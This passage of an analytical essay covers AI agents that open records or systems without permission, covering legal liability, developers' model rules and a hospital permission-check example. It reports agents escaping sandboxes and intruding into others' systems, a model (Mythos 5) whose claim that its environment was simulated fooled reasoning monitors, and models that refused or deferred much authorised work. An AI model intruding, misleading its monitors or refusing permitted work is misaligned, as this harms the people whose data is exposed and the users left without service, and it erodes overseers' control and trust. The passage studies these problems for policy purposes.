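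### Who answers for an intrusion nobody ordered

Privacy International asks who can be held to account when an agent, rather than a person, enters Hugging Face's systems in this way, and its developer neither authorised nor apparently anticipated the intrusion. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access an offence only if a person intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, and the people who set it running may honestly say they knew nothing about the intrusion.

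The Act also contains an offence of impairing computers, which covers someone who causes an unauthorised act and is reckless about the damage. In *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), HSF Kramer doubts that this offence would apply to someone who didn't know the agent would act against another organisation's computer. Australian prosecutors face a similar difficulty, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, because they must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access.

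American computer-crime law also requires knowing or intentional conduct. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a defendant who deliberately avoids learning the truth can still count as knowing it, but no court has yet applied this doctrine to an autonomous agent. The doctrine would probably apply to a manager who switched off the logs to avoid seeing what an agent was doing, but it would be much harder to use against a developer who merely monitored its agents poorly.

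It is fair to require knowledge before sending someone to prison. But if knowledge is the only basis for liability, a developer who supervises its agents closely takes a greater legal risk than one who doesn't. The American law on phone records offers a possible compromise, because it covers buyers who had reason to know that the records were obtained by fraud. Under a similar rule for agents, a court would ask what the developer had reason to expect. After the incidents of 2026, a large developer could hardly claim it had no reason to expect that an agent might leave a test.

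Civil claims are more straightforward. HSF Kramer expect courts to apply familiar negligence principles, such as whether the organisation running the agent took reasonable precautions. An employer can also be liable for what an employee does at work, even without knowing about it, though nobody has tested whether this extends to agents. There is a good argument that it should, because the developer or company that ran the agent chose to do so and expected to benefit, while the organisation whose computers it entered had no say.

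That argument is weaker against a private user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court treated a shopping assistant as the customer's tool. If courts took the same view of every agent's misconduct, they could blame the person least able to prevent it. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the British data protection regulator (ICO), says that leaving the governance of agents solely to their users is unsuitable in many cases, because members of the public are unlikely to have the necessary knowledge or skills.

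### What developers require of their models

Developers have begun to write rules that bear on access, though they start from different concerns. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a new section requires models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

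Following a user's intentions helps when the user has thought about the limits of a task. An employee who wants an invoice paid usually has no particular view about when the agent should open the recipient's file. The agent could follow her intentions and still read the file too soon, so it also has to consider the recipient.

OpenAI takes a more technical approach with dots, its always-on agents. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own, and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. This kind of check works well for rules about what an agent may do, but it will do less to enforce rules about what an agent may read unless it also treats opening a record as an action.

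Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, deals most directly with the pressure to finish, by requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Permission to fail is valuable, because an agent that can't accept failure has a reason to open any record it can reach. But most of the violations in DeputyBench happened before the agent had seen whether the condition for reading was met. The agent didn't yet know what the rule required, so it wasn't working around the rule.

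Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours firm rules when mistakes are severe and people need to be able to predict what a model will do. Both conditions apply to entering somebody else's system. Mythos 5 also showed how a task can distort the judgement that is supposed to restrain it. A short rule that a model needs permission to open something, even if it is able to, would leave less room for such distortion, and people could check the logs to see whether a model had followed it.

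### Checking before reading

Suppose a patient's sister messages a hospital's AI agent to ask for the patient's test results. The agent can open the results, the patient's notes and a list of people the patient allows the hospital to talk to. It should first find the hospital's rule, which is that staff may share results only with people on the list, and then check whether the sister is on it. It should do both before opening the results, because refusing to share them afterward wouldn't change the fact that it had read them.

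If the sister is on the list and the hospital has confirmed that the message comes from her, the agent should open only the results she asked about. If the list is blank, the agent should ask the patient or a member of staff. It shouldn't search the notes for signs that the sisters are close, because that would expose far more than the question requires and still wouldn't amount to permission. In the meantime, it should avoid replies like "I can't share her cancer results", which would reveal the most important part of them.

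If the agent opens the wrong file anyway, it should say so at once, so that somebody can delete any copies and decide whether to tell the patient. OpenAI says it discovered the Australian intrusion 54 days after it happened, and Stone describes a further delay of 30 days. The Australian government found no evidence that anyone's medical records were involved, but if they had been, the patients could not have protected themselves during those months. Under European data protection law, an organisation has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, whether a person or an agent broke in.

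People also need ways to find an agent's mistakes without relying on its own account. In Anthropic's tests, some monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Logs of what an agent opened are harder to dispute. It is better still for the hospital's record system to block access to the results until somebody has confirmed permission. Zhao and Lin recommend keeping such controls however good an agent's judgement becomes.

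An agent can also be too careful. GPT 6.2 Astra refused or deferred nearly a third of the work it had permission to do, and the related GPT 6.2 Sol refused or deferred 45.2 percent. In well over half of their failures on authorised work, these models never reached the record that would have settled whether they had permission. An honest employee whose invoice goes unpaid as a result could reasonably complain that the agent treated her request as suspect without doing enough to check it.

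A rough calculation shows how much this caution hinders legitimate work. Suppose a company's agent receives 1,000 requests and should refuse 50 of them. At the rates in DeputyBench, Astra would turn down or defer about 302 of the 950 legitimate requests and commit a violation in about 4 of the other 50. Neon would turn down about 69 legitimate requests and commit about 17 violations, all of them reads. Astra would prevent 13 more violations than Neon but turn down or defer 233 more legitimate requests, about 18 for each violation prevented. Real requests are probably easier than the benchmark's, so both kinds of error should be rarer in practice.

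Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what is in the records and what happens after a refusal. If the agent passes the request to a colleague who can settle it in five minutes, 18 short delays may be justified to keep one psychiatric file closed. But if it simply refuses, 18 suppliers may go unpaid to protect one set of bank details, and the staff will soon look for a less strict agent.
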